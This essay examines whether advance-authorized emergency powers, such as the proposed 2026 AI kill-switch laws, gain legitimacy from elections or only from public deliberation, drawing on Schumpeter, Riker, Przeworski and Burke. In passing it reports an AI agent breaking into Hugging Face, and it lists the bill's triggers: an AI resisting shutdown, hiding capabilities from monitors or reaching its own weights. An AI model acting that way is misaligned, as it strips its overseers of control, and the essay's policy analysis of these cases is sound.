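# Democratic Authorization of Contingency Plans: Informed Public Attention or Electoral Delegation

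## Contingency plans, advance authorization and legitimacy

Legislatures often decide in advance what a government may do in an emergency. A law passed in ordinary times gives an official a power to use if a stated event occurs, and the official may use it years later without going back to the legislature. Democratic theorists disagree about what gives such an action its authority. Some hold that the elections that produced the legislature are enough, while others hold that the public must also have known about the plan and understood it. The disagreement is sharpest over drastic measures that representatives approved while most voters were paying attention to something else.

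Proposals to let governments shut down AI systems raise the problem. Suppose Congress passes such a law in a quiet year, and the vote gets a day of news coverage. Four years later, a cabinet secretary uses the power against a system that millions of people rely on for work. Most of them first learn of the law from the shutdown notice. The secretary can point out that majorities in both chambers passed it and that voters have since had two chances to replace the people responsible. A user can answer that nobody she knows had heard of the law, so she had no occasion to object to it at either election. Both may be right about the facts, but they disagree about whether the user's ignorance of the law reduces the secretary's authority.

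### The five parts of a contingency plan

A contingency plan is a decision made now about what to do, and who will do it, if a stated event occurs. Advance authorization is legal permission, given before the event, to act if it occurs. Either can exist without the other. A finance ministry may keep a detailed plan for a bank collapse that no law yet permits, and a statute may permit an official to act in an emergency for which nobody has planned.

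Every plan has a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and an action that follows. The decision-maker is the person or body that judges whether the trigger has occurred and gives the order. The plan may set limits on the action, such as a maximum duration, and may provide for later review by a court, a legislature or the public.

What a vote on a contingency plan authorizes depends on how much the text fixes and how much it leaves to the official. A flood plan might let the head of the water authority open a spillway onto farmland for up to 72 hours once the river passes a set height at a named gauge, and require the official to account for the decision to the regional assembly afterwards. A farmer who has never read the plan could lose a crop under it, but the assembly at least knew roughly what it was approving. If the plan instead let the official open the spillway in response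 to "a serious threat to public safety", with no time limit, the same majority could pass it, but the assembly would have handed over much more power.

### Legitimacy, and what it is easy to confuse with it

Legitimacy here means a decision's moral standing to bind people who disagree with it. A decision can be legal without being legitimate. Where only men could vote, a parliament could pass a valid law on married women's property, but those women had good reason to deny that the law had any authority over them. A legitimate decision can also be unwise. If a fairly elected city council spends its transport budget on a tram line that hardly anyone rides, residents have a reason to vote the council out, but not to stop paying their taxes.

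Perceived legitimacy is the extent to which people regard a decision as rightfully made. If officials rig a vote count and hide the fraud, perceived legitimacy may be high even though the winner has no right to the office.

Popularity is also distinct from authorization, as the debate over AI shutdown powers shows. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring developers to keep a guaranteed ability to shut their systems down. The bill's sponsors chose which poll to cite, but even taken at face value, the figure shows only that voters like the idea. It does not show how many of them knew that a bill existed, whom they would trust to give the order, or what they would think of an order with no end date.

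### Three proposals from 2026

As of early December 2026, none of the three best-known proposals for an AI shutdown power is law.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on July 23. Two days earlier, the AI company OpenAI had disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. As a further reason for the bill, Lieu's office says that when the government wanted to stop two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities, the Commerce Department had to do it "awkwardly" with an export law. This matters to the argument over legitimacy because it shows that, without a plan, officials who think a situation is urgent may act anyway, under a statute that legislators passed for another purpose. Voters had no more chance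 to consider that use of the export law than they would have had to consider an obscure shutdown statute, and arguably less.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the seating of the new Congress in January. Members who lost in November or did not run again would be among those voting. If that fails, Lieu will be in a stronger position to press for the bill next year because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on November 18.

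The British proposal, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), is a single new clause, NC12, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled as an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. On June 3, 2026, the UK Parliament's website listed it as not yet considered by the House of Commons. Eleven other MPs had signed it, including Labour members, two Conservatives and one member of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, in Computer Weekly, reports that the campaign group ControlAI backs the clause and that the government has not endorsed it.

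California's proposal was at an earlier stage but had more official backing. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom released 85 pages of recommendations, which the state's Government Operations Agency prepared with outside experts and the state's emergency services office. The recommendations include an emergency shutdown authority and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, the process in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

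Recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, reported on December 1 that, by Newsom's account, four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. Newsom also planned to issue an executive order the following week so that state agencies could begin administrative work before any of those bills passed. A new legislature takes its seats on December 7. Xavier Becerra, who is about to succeed Newsom as governor, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law." Congress could still limit what states may require. Broadband Breakfast describes another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, which as introduced would bar states from adding transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations for AI developers. One of its sponsors has since published a summary under which more protective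 state laws would survive.

### What each proposal fixes and what it leaves open

The American bill has the most detailed trigger. A draft dated July 13, which Lieu's office published, lets the Secretary of Homeland Security act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, and it lists four kinds:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
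- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" arises, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples in the draft include altering safety restrictions without permission and gaining access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

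Only the item about deaths and damage requires anyone to have been harmed. The loss-of-control item is so broad that a determined Secretary could probably apply it to a fairly ordinary malfunction. In other respects the trigger is narrow. The incident must happen outside "red-teaming" (deliberate attacks on a system to find its faults) and other structured testing. The system must have cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and the company must offer it to third parties and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

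It is doubtful that these conditions would have let the Secretary use the emergency power in response to the Hugging Face breach, even though Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to it. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach began during an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released. The government's lawyers could argue that the test was over once the agent reached someone else's servers, but they would still have to explain how a rule about products on the market applies to an unreleased model.

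Under NC12, the Secretary of State can act before a catastrophe happens, but must have reasonable grounds to think that an important network or information system has been compromised, that an AI system in a data center caused or contributed to the compromise, and that it poses a "catastrophic risk." The clause defines that risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

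California could order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency," a term the governor's summary does not define. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, writes that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone awry. The state would therefore act only if a company refused to, and the statute's drafters will have to decide how long a company may take before delay counts as refusal.

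The American Secretary would have to choose an action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, from suspending particular accounts to shutting the system down. The Secretary would act through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. NC12 goes further in one respect, because it covers whole data centers as well as AI systems. Data centers commonly host many customers, so a direction under NC12 could cut off businesses that have no connection with the emergency.

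NC12 would also allow the government to give the minister the power to order a shutdown through later regulations, rather than granting that power directly. An MP who voted for the clause would be approving the outline of a plan before its working details existed. The American draft does something similar, but to a lesser degree. The Secretary would update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" by rule every year, so the law could extend to a company that Congress never had in mind without another vote.

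The American draft gives companies more ways to challenge an order than it gives anyone else. A company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and a petition left unanswered counts as refused. The company may also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Users and businesses that depend on the system would be notified as far as practicable, but the draft gives them no right to petition. A company that defies an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The draft sets no maximum duration, so an order would last until the Secretary lifts it, a court overturns it or Congress legislates again.

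NC12 has no maximum duration either, though it would require rules on what a data center must do before it resumes operations, including measures to prevent a repeat. If a minister went beyond directing a shutdown and enforced it by closing premises or turning systems off, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation.

Both texts give the legislature a modest role after the event. The American Secretary must send Congress a report that identifies the company, the action and the determination behind it, but there is no stated deadline. A non-disclosure clause would shield what companies submit from freedom-of-information requests. Congress need not vote, at the time or afterwards. To end an order, members would have to pass a new law, which the president could veto. NC12, by contrast, would require the minister to report to Parliament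 within seven days and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The public would at least learn what had happened and why from a debate in the first week, even though the shutdown would not depend on the outcome.

### Incident triggers, capability triggers and capability jumps

Most of these provisions use incident triggers, which respond to harm or misbehavior. A plan can instead use a capability trigger, which responds to a measured or expected level of ability. For example, a law might require a pause once a model can do the research needed to train its successor, even if no model has yet done damage.

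California's proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement comes closest to this, targeting a dangerous ability before it has hurt anyone. State Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker have proposed what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes as "speed limits" for AI. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), their bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI labs can devote to self-improvement, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. The caps are more a standing limit than a trigger, but the quarterly adjustment lets an agency decide how much acceleration is too much.

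The case for acting on what AI systems can do, before they cause harm, rests largely on the possibility of a capability jump, meaning a rise in AI capabilities too fast for legislatures to respond to in time through ordinary lawmaking. Whether a rise counts as a jump therefore depends on the speed of the legislature as well as the speed of the technology.

The main worry about the technology is that AI will do more and more of the research that produces new AI. The Governor of California's announcement refers to "escalating concerns" about companies' push to have AI create new models "in a self-sustaining loop," and warns that people could lose track of how the technology develops and lose control over it. The announcement argues for the government's own proposals and does not measure how fast models are improving.

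The Kill Switch Act shows roughly how long a legislature can take even when it hurries. Lieu and Moran introduced it in July. If Congress passed it at the end of December, which would be quick, the rules requiring companies to maintain a shutdown capability would be due 90 days later, in late March. That is eight months after the bill was introduced. If AI's help with research doubled the pace of AI improvement, those eight months would bring as much improvement as sixteen months did before. A bill drafted for one generation of models could take effect when the next is already in use.

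Even a doubling would not be a capability jump by itself, since legislatures have coped with fast-moving industries before. A jump becomes more plausible if AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, because those better systems may speed it up further. A legislature that plans around last year's pace would then fall further and further behind. The loop could also weaken, for instance if limited computing power or slow experiments hold the research back. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which is happening, because the research goes on inside the companies. The bill from Bonta and Becker would partly address this by requiring monthly safety reports and independent verification of them, according to Focal News.

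A jump in capability would probably appear first in models that a company was still using only internally. The American bill focuses on products offered to others, so it would be poorly suited to respond. A capability trigger could respond, but it would put more strain on the official's authority. After an incident, the secretary can point to the deaths or the damage. When a capability trigger fires, the service may be working well, with no visible harm. The official would be asking millions of people to give up the service because of a technical measurement or forecast that few of them could check. There would be no time to pass a new law, so the official's authority would have to come from a decision the legislature had already made.

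Democratic theorists offer three main standards for judging whether that earlier decision is good enough. On the minimalist standard, a plan is legitimate if the rulers who adopted it won competitive elections and voters can remove them the same way. On the trustee standard, it is legitimate if representatives used their own judgment in the public's interest and remain answerable for it. On the deliberative standard, it is legitimate only if the people it binds could examine, contest and endorse the reasons for it in actual public discussion. The user who learned of the shutdown law from a notice on her screen has no complaint on the minimalist standard, so long as the elections were competitive. Her complaint on the trustee standard depends on how carefully Congress did its work. She has a serious complaint on the deliberative standard, even if Congress did that work well.

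## Electoral delegation: the minimalist standard

Under the minimalist standard, a contingency plan that elected rulers adopt by the usual procedure is legitimate, whether or not anyone outside the legislature noticed. The standard still rules out some plans, and its best-known defense is less convincing for irreversible emergency measures.

### Voters choose who decides

The economist Joseph Schumpeter gave the standard its classic statement in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). In what he calls the classical doctrine, the people have a will about each issue and elect representatives to carry it out. Schumpeter reverses this order, so that the people produce a government, which then decides the issues. He defines democracy as an arrangement in which politicians gain the power to decide through "a competitive struggle for the people's vote." Producing a government includes evicting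 it, and Schumpeter thinks voters normally restrain their leaders only by refusing to reelect them.

Schumpeter rejected the classical doctrine because he did not believe there was a popular will to carry out. Part of his case is that most citizens know and think little about national affairs, but the rest applies even if citizens are well informed. He argues in *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy* that people disagree about ultimate values, and that argument cannot bring them all to one view of the common good. Even people who share a goal may disagree about what it requires, as when everyone wants health but they disagree about vaccination.

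Schumpeter also thought voters should not direct the people they elect. Once they have elected someone, "political action is his business and not theirs." This rules out formal instructions as well as bombarding members of parliament with letters and telegrams, which he regarded as "political back-seat driving." On this view, someone who writes to her representative to oppose the AI Kill Switch Act is interfering in work she has delegated. A minimalist can drop this restriction, because Schumpeter offers it as a condition for democracy to work well and his definition of democracy does not depend on it.

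His remarks on experts and emergencies bear more directly on contingency plans. He says elected politicians should decide whether the country has a criminal code and settle a few contested points in it, but will have to take specialists' advice on the rest. An agency can likewise work outside electoral competition if legislators have passed the law that creates its power and the government keeps general supervision. A cabinet department's shutdown power fits this pattern.

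Schumpeter observes that practically all constitutions allow for a temporary monopoly of leadership in emergencies, as Rome did with its dictators. Democratic competition is only suspended if the monopoly ends at a fixed time or with a short emergency, but democracy is over if the monopoly has no time limit. An AI shutdown order with no end date is far from dictatorship, since elections go on as before. But by the same reasoning, minimalists have grounds to insist on time limits for any emergency power that could affect the elections themselves.

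### Why elections cannot reveal a popular will

The American political scientist William Riker reached a similar conclusion in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), and his argument works even if voters are perfectly informed and rational. Riker uses "populism" to mean the view that policy ought to be whatever the people want. He objects, as Ingham (2013) explains in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, that there is often nothing the people want as a group that a vote could reveal.

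Ingham illustrates the problem with three options for a war, and the same pattern can arise over a shutdown law. Suppose the choice is between no shutdown power, a power that requires a judge's approval, and a power that a cabinet secretary can use alone. Three groups of equal size rank the options differently. One of them, the all-or-nothing group, thinks a power that requires a judge's approval would be worse than none because the approval would always come too late.

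| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | No power | Judge's approval | Secretary alone |
| Moderates | Judge's approval | Secretary alone | No power |
| All-or-nothing | Secretary alone | No power | Judge's approval |

Two-thirds prefer requiring a judge's approval to letting the secretary act alone, and two-thirds prefer letting the secretary act alone to granting no power. But two-thirds also prefer granting no power to requiring a judge's approval. Whatever the legislature does, two-thirds would have preferred another option. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the winner. If the first vote is between the two versions of the power, the judge's version wins and then loses to no power. If the first vote is between no power and the judge's version, no power wins and then loses to letting the secretary act alone.

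This is Condorcet's paradox. Riker thought such situations were common. He also thought, as Dowding (2006) recounts in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, that nobody can tell from a result whether agenda-setting or insincere voting produced it. Elections still let citizens vote leaders out of office, a power Riker called an "intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto."

Scholars dispute how often the paradox occurs. Gerry Mackie devoted much of *Democracy Defended* (2003) to arguing that Riker's examples do not hold up and that such cycles are rare. Dowding grants that Riker sometimes slides from "we cannot always be sure that a result is free of manipulation" to "we can never be sure." Ingham thinks Mackie overstates the case, because when a choice has several dimensions, as in dividing a budget among three programs, usually no option beats every other, even if the legislature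 never visibly cycles. Ingham's point probably applies to emergency powers too, since they also have several dimensions, including trigger, decision-maker and duration.

Ingham objects to Riker's own position on different grounds, arguing that the ability to remove rulers does not by itself give anyone control over what they do. He imagines a country where anyone may run for office but only members of a privileged class do so. They all hold the same policy views, and none of them minds losing. Voters can remove any of them, but the replacement will govern in the same way. Under Riker's theory, nothing about this arrangement is undemocratic.

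Contingency plans can produce a milder version of the situation in Ingham's country. The American and British shutdown proposals both have cross-party support. If all the main parties support a plan, a voter who opposes it can help vote out the politicians who wrote it, but their likely replacements support it too. A minimalist would answer that she is free to run for office herself, and that some party will take up her cause if enough people share it.

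Dowding's defense of Riker is more modest. He argues that it is enough for good officials to have a better chance of keeping their seats than bad ones, because officials then have a reason to behave well. That seems right for policies whose results show up before the next election, but it is less reassuring for a plan that may sit unused for ten years, since the legislators who drafted it badly may have retired by the time anyone finds out.

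### Why the losers comply

Schumpeter and Riker describe what elections can and cannot do, but a person on the losing side may still ask why she should accept the result. The best-known minimalist answer comes from the political scientist Adam Przeworski in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999). He starts from the premise that conflicts of values and interests remain even after discussion, which may soften or harden them, so some people will have to live under a decision they think is wrong. He takes it as obvious that people want to settle such conflicts without bloodshed. His last premise is that elections make this possible, because losers who have a decent chance of winning later do better by waiting than by fighting. Winners also have a reason to hold the next election, since trying to keep power for good could provoke violent resistance.

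To show how little this requires, Przeworski imagines a country that picks its government by tossing a coin. The government would have no reason to please anyone, because nothing it did would affect the next toss. Both sides might still accept the result, as long as each expected to govern eventually.

Unlike a coin toss, voting shows each side how many people it would face in a fight, which is why Przeworski likes the description of ballots as "paper stones." Voting also gives the government its authority to compel people. "It is voting that authorizes coercion, not reasons behind it," he writes. This claim directly contradicts the deliberative standard.

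Przeworski also argues that rival groups take turns in office instead of signing a permanent bargain because no contract can cover every situation that might arise. Whoever controlled the decisions it left out would use them to become stronger. The groups therefore agree on what they can specify and alternate control over the rest. A contingency plan adds one more decision to the written terms. A vague plan adds very little, because whoever is in office when the plan is triggered will still decide most of what matters.

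The premise about waiting can be written as a simple inequality. This is an illustration and is much cruder than Przeworski's own model. Losers comply if

L + d[pW + (1 − p)L] ≥ R

Here L is the value of losing an election, W is the value of winning one, and p is the losers' chance of winning next time. The weight they put on the future is d, from 0 to 1. R is the value of resisting, after allowing for the risk of failure and punishment.

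Suppose W = 10, L = 2, p = 0.5, d = 0.8 and R = 5. The next term is worth 6 to the losers on average, because they have an even chance of getting 10 or 2. They discount this to 4.8 because it lies in the future. Adding the 2 they get now makes 6.8, which is more than 5, so they comply. With the other numbers unchanged, they would comply as long as their chance of winning stayed above about 22%. A government that rigs the electoral rules may push their chance below that point.

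In *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, Przeworski (2024) restates his view that as long as democracy survives, "defeats are always temporary." Americans who thought the 2000 election was a disaster could look forward to 2004, and when that went worse for them, to 2008. On this view, a government stops being democratic when it makes itself impossible to remove. Short of that, a law is democratic if a freely elected legislature passed it by the proper procedure. By this test, even a French immigration law that Przeworski calls repulsive would be democratic.

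This explains why compliance is prudent, but it doesn't show that a decision is morally binding. Przeworski himself is not persuaded that the right to vote creates a duty to respect the outcome. To get from his argument to legitimacy, a minimalist has to add a premise, perhaps that people have a duty to support an arrangement that spares everyone violence, provided it leaves them a real chance of winning. I think most people would accept that premise, but it makes a government's authority over the losers depend on whether they still have something to win.

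### When the loss is permanent

Now suppose the government does something no election can undo. If the losers win next time, they will get 2 instead of 10, because what they cared about is gone. Their chance of winning therefore no longer affects the sum, which becomes 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. This is less than 5, so they do not comply.

Emergency measures are especially likely to cause losses that later governments cannot reverse. Suppose a government breaches a dike to save a city, and the water destroys a valley that the same families have farmed for centuries. The next government can compensate them, but it cannot give them back the valley. Przeworski says that defeats are temporary, which is always true of who holds office but only sometimes true of what a government does. Irreversible emergency action therefore strains minimalism on its own terms, because minimalists ask losers to accept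 defeat on the grounds that they could win later, and winning later would not undo these families' loss. A critic can make this objection without claiming that the families deserved a debate or an explanation.

One reply is that people care about many things, so one permanent loss still leaves them plenty to compete for. The inequality supports this up to a point. With the same numbers, losers will comply as long as a later victory would still be worth at least 5.5 of the original 10. Most permanent losses, such as a demolished railway station, are far too small to stop losers from complying. The problem arises for people who lose nearly everything at once, like the families in the valley, and there may be too few of them to have much chance of winning an election anyway.

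A government can also get compliance by penalizing resistance. If penalties push R below 3.6, the losers will give in, and the American bill's daily fines would presumably have that effect on most companies. But a dictatorship can get obedience the same way, so this does not help defend the minimalist's explanation of why elections matter.

An uprising over an AI shutdown order is unlikely. In the data Przeworski used in 1999, no democracy had fallen in a country with an income per person above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1976. Milder resistance is more plausible, such as a company stalling or an engineer copying a model to servers abroad.

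Inaction can also do harm that no later election can reverse, as when people die because a government waited. Minimalism therefore does not favor restraint as such, but it does give governments a reason to choose, among measures that would work, the ones their successors can reverse. AI shutdown plans differ a good deal in how reversible they are.

### Why minimalists need no mandate

Politicians often defend their actions by claiming a mandate, meaning that the election authorized a particular policy and not only a set of officeholders. Minimalists do not need this claim, which is usually weak.

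Dahl (1988), in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, breaks the presidential version of the claim into four steps:

1. The election gives the winner legal authority.
2. It shows that more voters preferred the winner to any other candidate.
3. It shows that a clear majority prefer the winner because of the winner's policies and want those policies carried out.
4. The winner's policies should therefore prevail when Congress disagrees.

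The third step may be false, and if it is, the fourth fails too. A minimalist can stop after the second step, because on this view winning the election entitles the winner to govern, whatever the voters had in mind.

Dahl's main example is the election of 1980. The incoming vice president called Ronald Reagan's victory, with 50.9% of the vote, a mandate for peace, freedom and prosperity, among other things. The Fulcrum describes Donald Trump making a similar claim within hours of the November 2024 vote. According to Good Authority's *Should losing a presidential election mean giving up your agenda?*, political science research finds that voters tend not to choose candidates based on policy.

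The election of 1832 is a better case for a mandate. Andrew Jackson had vetoed a bill to renew the charter of the Bank of the United States, and the bank became the main issue of the campaign. Even his opponents privately regarded his victory as something like popular approval of the veto. A contingency plan is unlikely to dominate an election in that way, since it concerns an event that may never happen.

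Dahl draws on the political scientist Stanley Kelley, whose version of mandate theory adds that governments should not make major changes, "except in emergencies," until voters have had a chance to consider them at an election. A legislature that adopts a contingency plan in a quiet year is not acting in an emergency, so Kelley's rule would require it to put the plan before the voters first. When an official later uses the plan, there is an emergency, so the exception applies. A government could exploit this by passing the plan as a mere precaution and later invoking the emergency, without ever defending the policy in an election.

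Mandate claims can fail even if voters care only about policy. *The Ostrogorski Paradox* (Kelly 1989) gives an example with five voters and three issues. Suppose Party A supports a shutdown power, a carbon tax and a new rail line, while Party B opposes all three. Each voter supports the party they agree with on more issues.

| Voter | Shutdown power | Carbon tax | Rail line | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
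| 1 | For | For | Against | A |
| 2 | For | Against | For | A |
| 3 | Against | For | For | A |
| 4 | Against | Against | Against | B |
| 5 | Against | Against | Against | B |

Party A wins by three votes to two, yet three of the five voters oppose each of its promises, the shutdown power, the carbon tax and the rail line. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, points out that such results look less strange once one sees that they involve several different majorities. Here voters 4 and 5 are in the majority on every issue, but a different voter joins them each time.

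Kelly estimated how often this would happen by drawing 100,000 random sets of preferences for each electorate size. With three issues, the paradox occurred in about 1.5% of cases with five voters and 3.6% with 21 voters. With seven issues, it occurred in fewer than 1%. Real opinions are not random, so these figures are only a rough guide, but the full paradox is probably unusual. But a mandate for one plan can fail much more easily, because it fails if most voters oppose that plan, even if they agree with the winner about everything else.

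Some political scientists think elections can still confer a looser mandate. McDonald, Budge and Mendes, in *What Are Elections For?*, defend a "median mandate," in which elections give the decisive position to the party closest to the voter in the middle. This may well describe how elections affect the general direction of policy on taxes and spending, but it helps less with a shutdown power, which has sponsors on both the left and the right.

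If elections reveal so little about voters' views on particular policies, the secretary who ordered the shutdown cannot conclude that voters approved of the law just because they returned the same legislators in the two elections since it passed. A minimalist can cite those elections only as evidence that voters were able to remove the people responsible.

### What the standard demands of a plan

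Under the minimalist standard, a plan must meet three conditions to be legitimate. The legislators who adopt it must have won office in competitive elections and must hold such elections again. A later majority must be able to repeal it through the ordinary procedure. The plan must also not protect incumbents from losing elections.

Przeworski accepts that competitive elections depend on civil and political rights, neutral election officials and laws that are stable, predictable and public. Even a minimalist therefore expects a shutdown law to be published, although the standard doesn't require citizens to read it. If Congress passed the Kill Switch Act in the current lame-duck session, a minimalist would have to accept the votes of defeated members, because they still hold office by election. Voters would have no further way to punish those members, but the next Congress could repeal the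 law.

Repeal is easier in Britain than in the United States. A simple majority in Parliament could repeal the British clause, if the government allowed time for it. In the United States, a president who wanted to keep the power could veto the repeal, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers of Congress. A simple majority may therefore be unable to withdraw a power that it granted. This is true of any federal law, but it matters more for one that gives power to the president's own cabinet. An expiry date would solve the problem, because the power would lapse unless Congress voted to keep it.

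The rule against protecting incumbents is the hardest to apply. Suppose that, under the American draft, a Secretary cited a covered incident and ordered a company to suspend the opposition campaign's accounts a month before an election. The order would stay in force while the company asked for reconsideration, and a court might not rule until after the vote. A minimalist should worry about this more than almost anything else in the bill.

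Motives are a poor guide to whether a measure crosses the line. Przeworski's examples are Silvio Berlusconi in Italy and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey, who each made it possible or easier for citizens abroad to vote, apparently because they expected to gain. Both could say they were extending democratic rights, and Berlusconi's plan backfired. With a shutdown power, restricting in advance what an official may do near an election would be safer than trying to work out the official's motives afterwards.

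### Whether fair procedure is worth more than that

Nadia Urbinati and Maria Paula Saffon, in *Procedural Democracy, the Bulwark of Equal Liberty* (2013), agree with the minimalists that good results do not make a decision democratic. But they think fair procedure has value beyond choosing leaders, because it secures citizens' equal political liberty. That liberty covers much of what people do between elections, such as forming opinions, organizing and contesting decisions.

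On this view, a legislature could wrong the opponents of a shutdown law by rushing it through before they could organize, even if they would have lost anyway. If the bill spent a year in open committee hearings and nobody took an interest, the opponents would have much less to complain about. Equal liberty requires that people have the opportunity to take part, and it is up to them whether they use it.

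A minimalist can reply that the standard already includes most of this. Schumpeter expected free competition for office to bring considerable freedom of discussion and the press, and Przeworski includes civil and political rights among the conditions for a genuine election. Przeworski also warns that the more values people attach to democracy, the less likely they are to find it anywhere. Asking for more invites an argument about how much opportunity is enough. The losing side can nearly always say that the debate was too short, and if that were a good reason to disobey, elections would settle few disputes.

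I find this reply convincing against demands for ever more debate, but it does not explain why everyone's vote should count equally. If peace were all that mattered, Przeworski's coin toss might be enough. He argues that voting also shows who would win a fight, but concedes that it stops doing so once war is fought by professionals with advanced weapons. Urbinati and Saffon can explain why even people who would be useless in a fight should have an equal vote.

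On their view, the families in the flooded valley might also have a reason to accept the decision if the procedure treated them as the equals of the people in the city. The prospect of winning the next election gives them no such reason, because their land will still be gone. A minimalist who uses the argument from equal treatment has to admit that elections are valuable for more than keeping the peace and removing bad rulers.

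## Trustee representation: judgment for an inattentive public

Suppose two legislatures pass shutdown laws with identical wording. In the first, members spend six months hearing from engineers and from hospitals that depend on AI systems, and checking whether the bill's trigger would have covered recent incidents. In the second, party leaders want something to announce before a holiday, and most members vote without reading the text. If the members of both legislatures won competitive elections, a minimalist must consider the laws equally legitimate. Under the trustee standard, the second law is defective because a law's authority depends on representatives having used their own judgment in the public's interest.

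The trustee standard appeals to defenders of contingency plans because it allows a plan to be legitimate even if voters haven't paid attention to it. But representatives must also remain answerable for their judgment, and it is hard to see how they can be if nobody is paying attention.

### What representatives owe

The classic statement of trustee representation is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (1774), which he gave on winning one of the city's seats in the British Parliament. Bristol's other new member had just said that constituents should be able to give their representatives binding instructions, and Burke disagreed. He argued that a representative should give great weight to his constituents' wishes and always put their interest before his own, but that he owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment," and betrays them if he gives up that judgment to please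 them.

Burke concedes that if government were a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail. But he thinks government is a matter of reason, and that it makes no sense to settle a question before discussing it, or to leave the decision to people 300 miles from the debate. This argument poses a slight problem for contingency plans, because a legislature that tells an official exactly what to do in a future emergency is also deciding before anyone knows the facts. Burke's reasoning favors leaving the official some discretion, although legislators can still settle in advance who will decide and how long an order may last.

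*Federalist 63* (1788), an essay defending the proposed U.S. Constitution that scholars usually attribute to James Madison, is more concerned with time. It argues that some policies need years of attention and a series of measures, so the country needs a senate that lasts long enough to be "justly and effectually answerable" for them. A senate can also protect the people from their own "temporary errors and delusions." But the essay holds that the community's "cool and deliberate sense" ought to prevail in the end, so the senate should slow public opinion down but not ignore it.

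Burke and *Federalist 63* both assume a public that holds an opinion, possibly a foolish one. Most people have no opinion about a shutdown law they have never heard of. A legislator who votes for it defies nobody, which makes her position easier to defend than Burke's. But she gets no warning if she has misjudged what her constituents need, because the people who would have complained don't know about the law.

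The political theorist Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) covers this case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that Pitkin separates "formalistic" views, which concern how representatives gain and can lose their position, from "substantive" views, which concern what they do for the people they represent. Formalistic views contain no standard for judging a representative's conduct, and minimalism is similar. Pitkin argues that representatives must act in the interest of the represented and be responsive to their wishes. They need not carry out any actual wish, but the wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant."

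On this view, a member of Congress can represent people who have never heard of the bill she is voting on. But their silence is not enough to show that she has represented them. The user who learned of the law from a shutdown notice might have objected if she had known about it, and her representative should have considered that objection and be able to answer it.

### Whose good, whose judgment and what sanction

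Theorists often contrast trustees, who follow their own judgment, with delegates, who follow their constituents' preferences. Andrew Rehfeld argued in 2009 that this contrast mixes up three questions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. The example of a legislator whose district contains a large data center helps separate them.

| Rehfeld's question | What it means for her vote on a shutdown law |
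|---|---|
| Whose good does she aim at? | The whole country's, or that of a district that would lose jobs if the center closed |
| Whose judgment does she rely on? | Her own, or someone else's, such as her constituents' |
| How responsive is she to sanctions? | Very, if she badly wants to be reelected, or hardly at all, if she is about to retire |

The answers can come in any combination. She might aim at the national good, defer to her constituents about how to achieve it, and not care whether she keeps her seat.

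Rehfeld's third question applies to the plan to pass the AI Kill Switch Act in the current lame-duck session. Members who lost in November may judge the bill unusually well, because they no longer need campaign donations or good headlines. But they will not have to answer to voters for it, so someone who applies the trustee standard should want the bill to pass with the votes of members who will face voters again.

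Burke's career shows how a trustee can escape that test. According to an editor's note to Burke's speech, his Bristol constituents became so discontented that he clearly could not win in 1780, so he withdrew and stayed in Parliament by accepting a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham.

Jane Mansbridge, a political scientist at Harvard, drew a different set of distinctions in 2003. In promissory representation, voters judge representatives by their campaign promises, which is little help with a plan nobody mentioned in the campaign. In anticipatory representation, politicians do what they expect voters to reward at the next election. In gyroscopic representation, they follow their own convictions, and voters have influence because they chose someone whose convictions they share.

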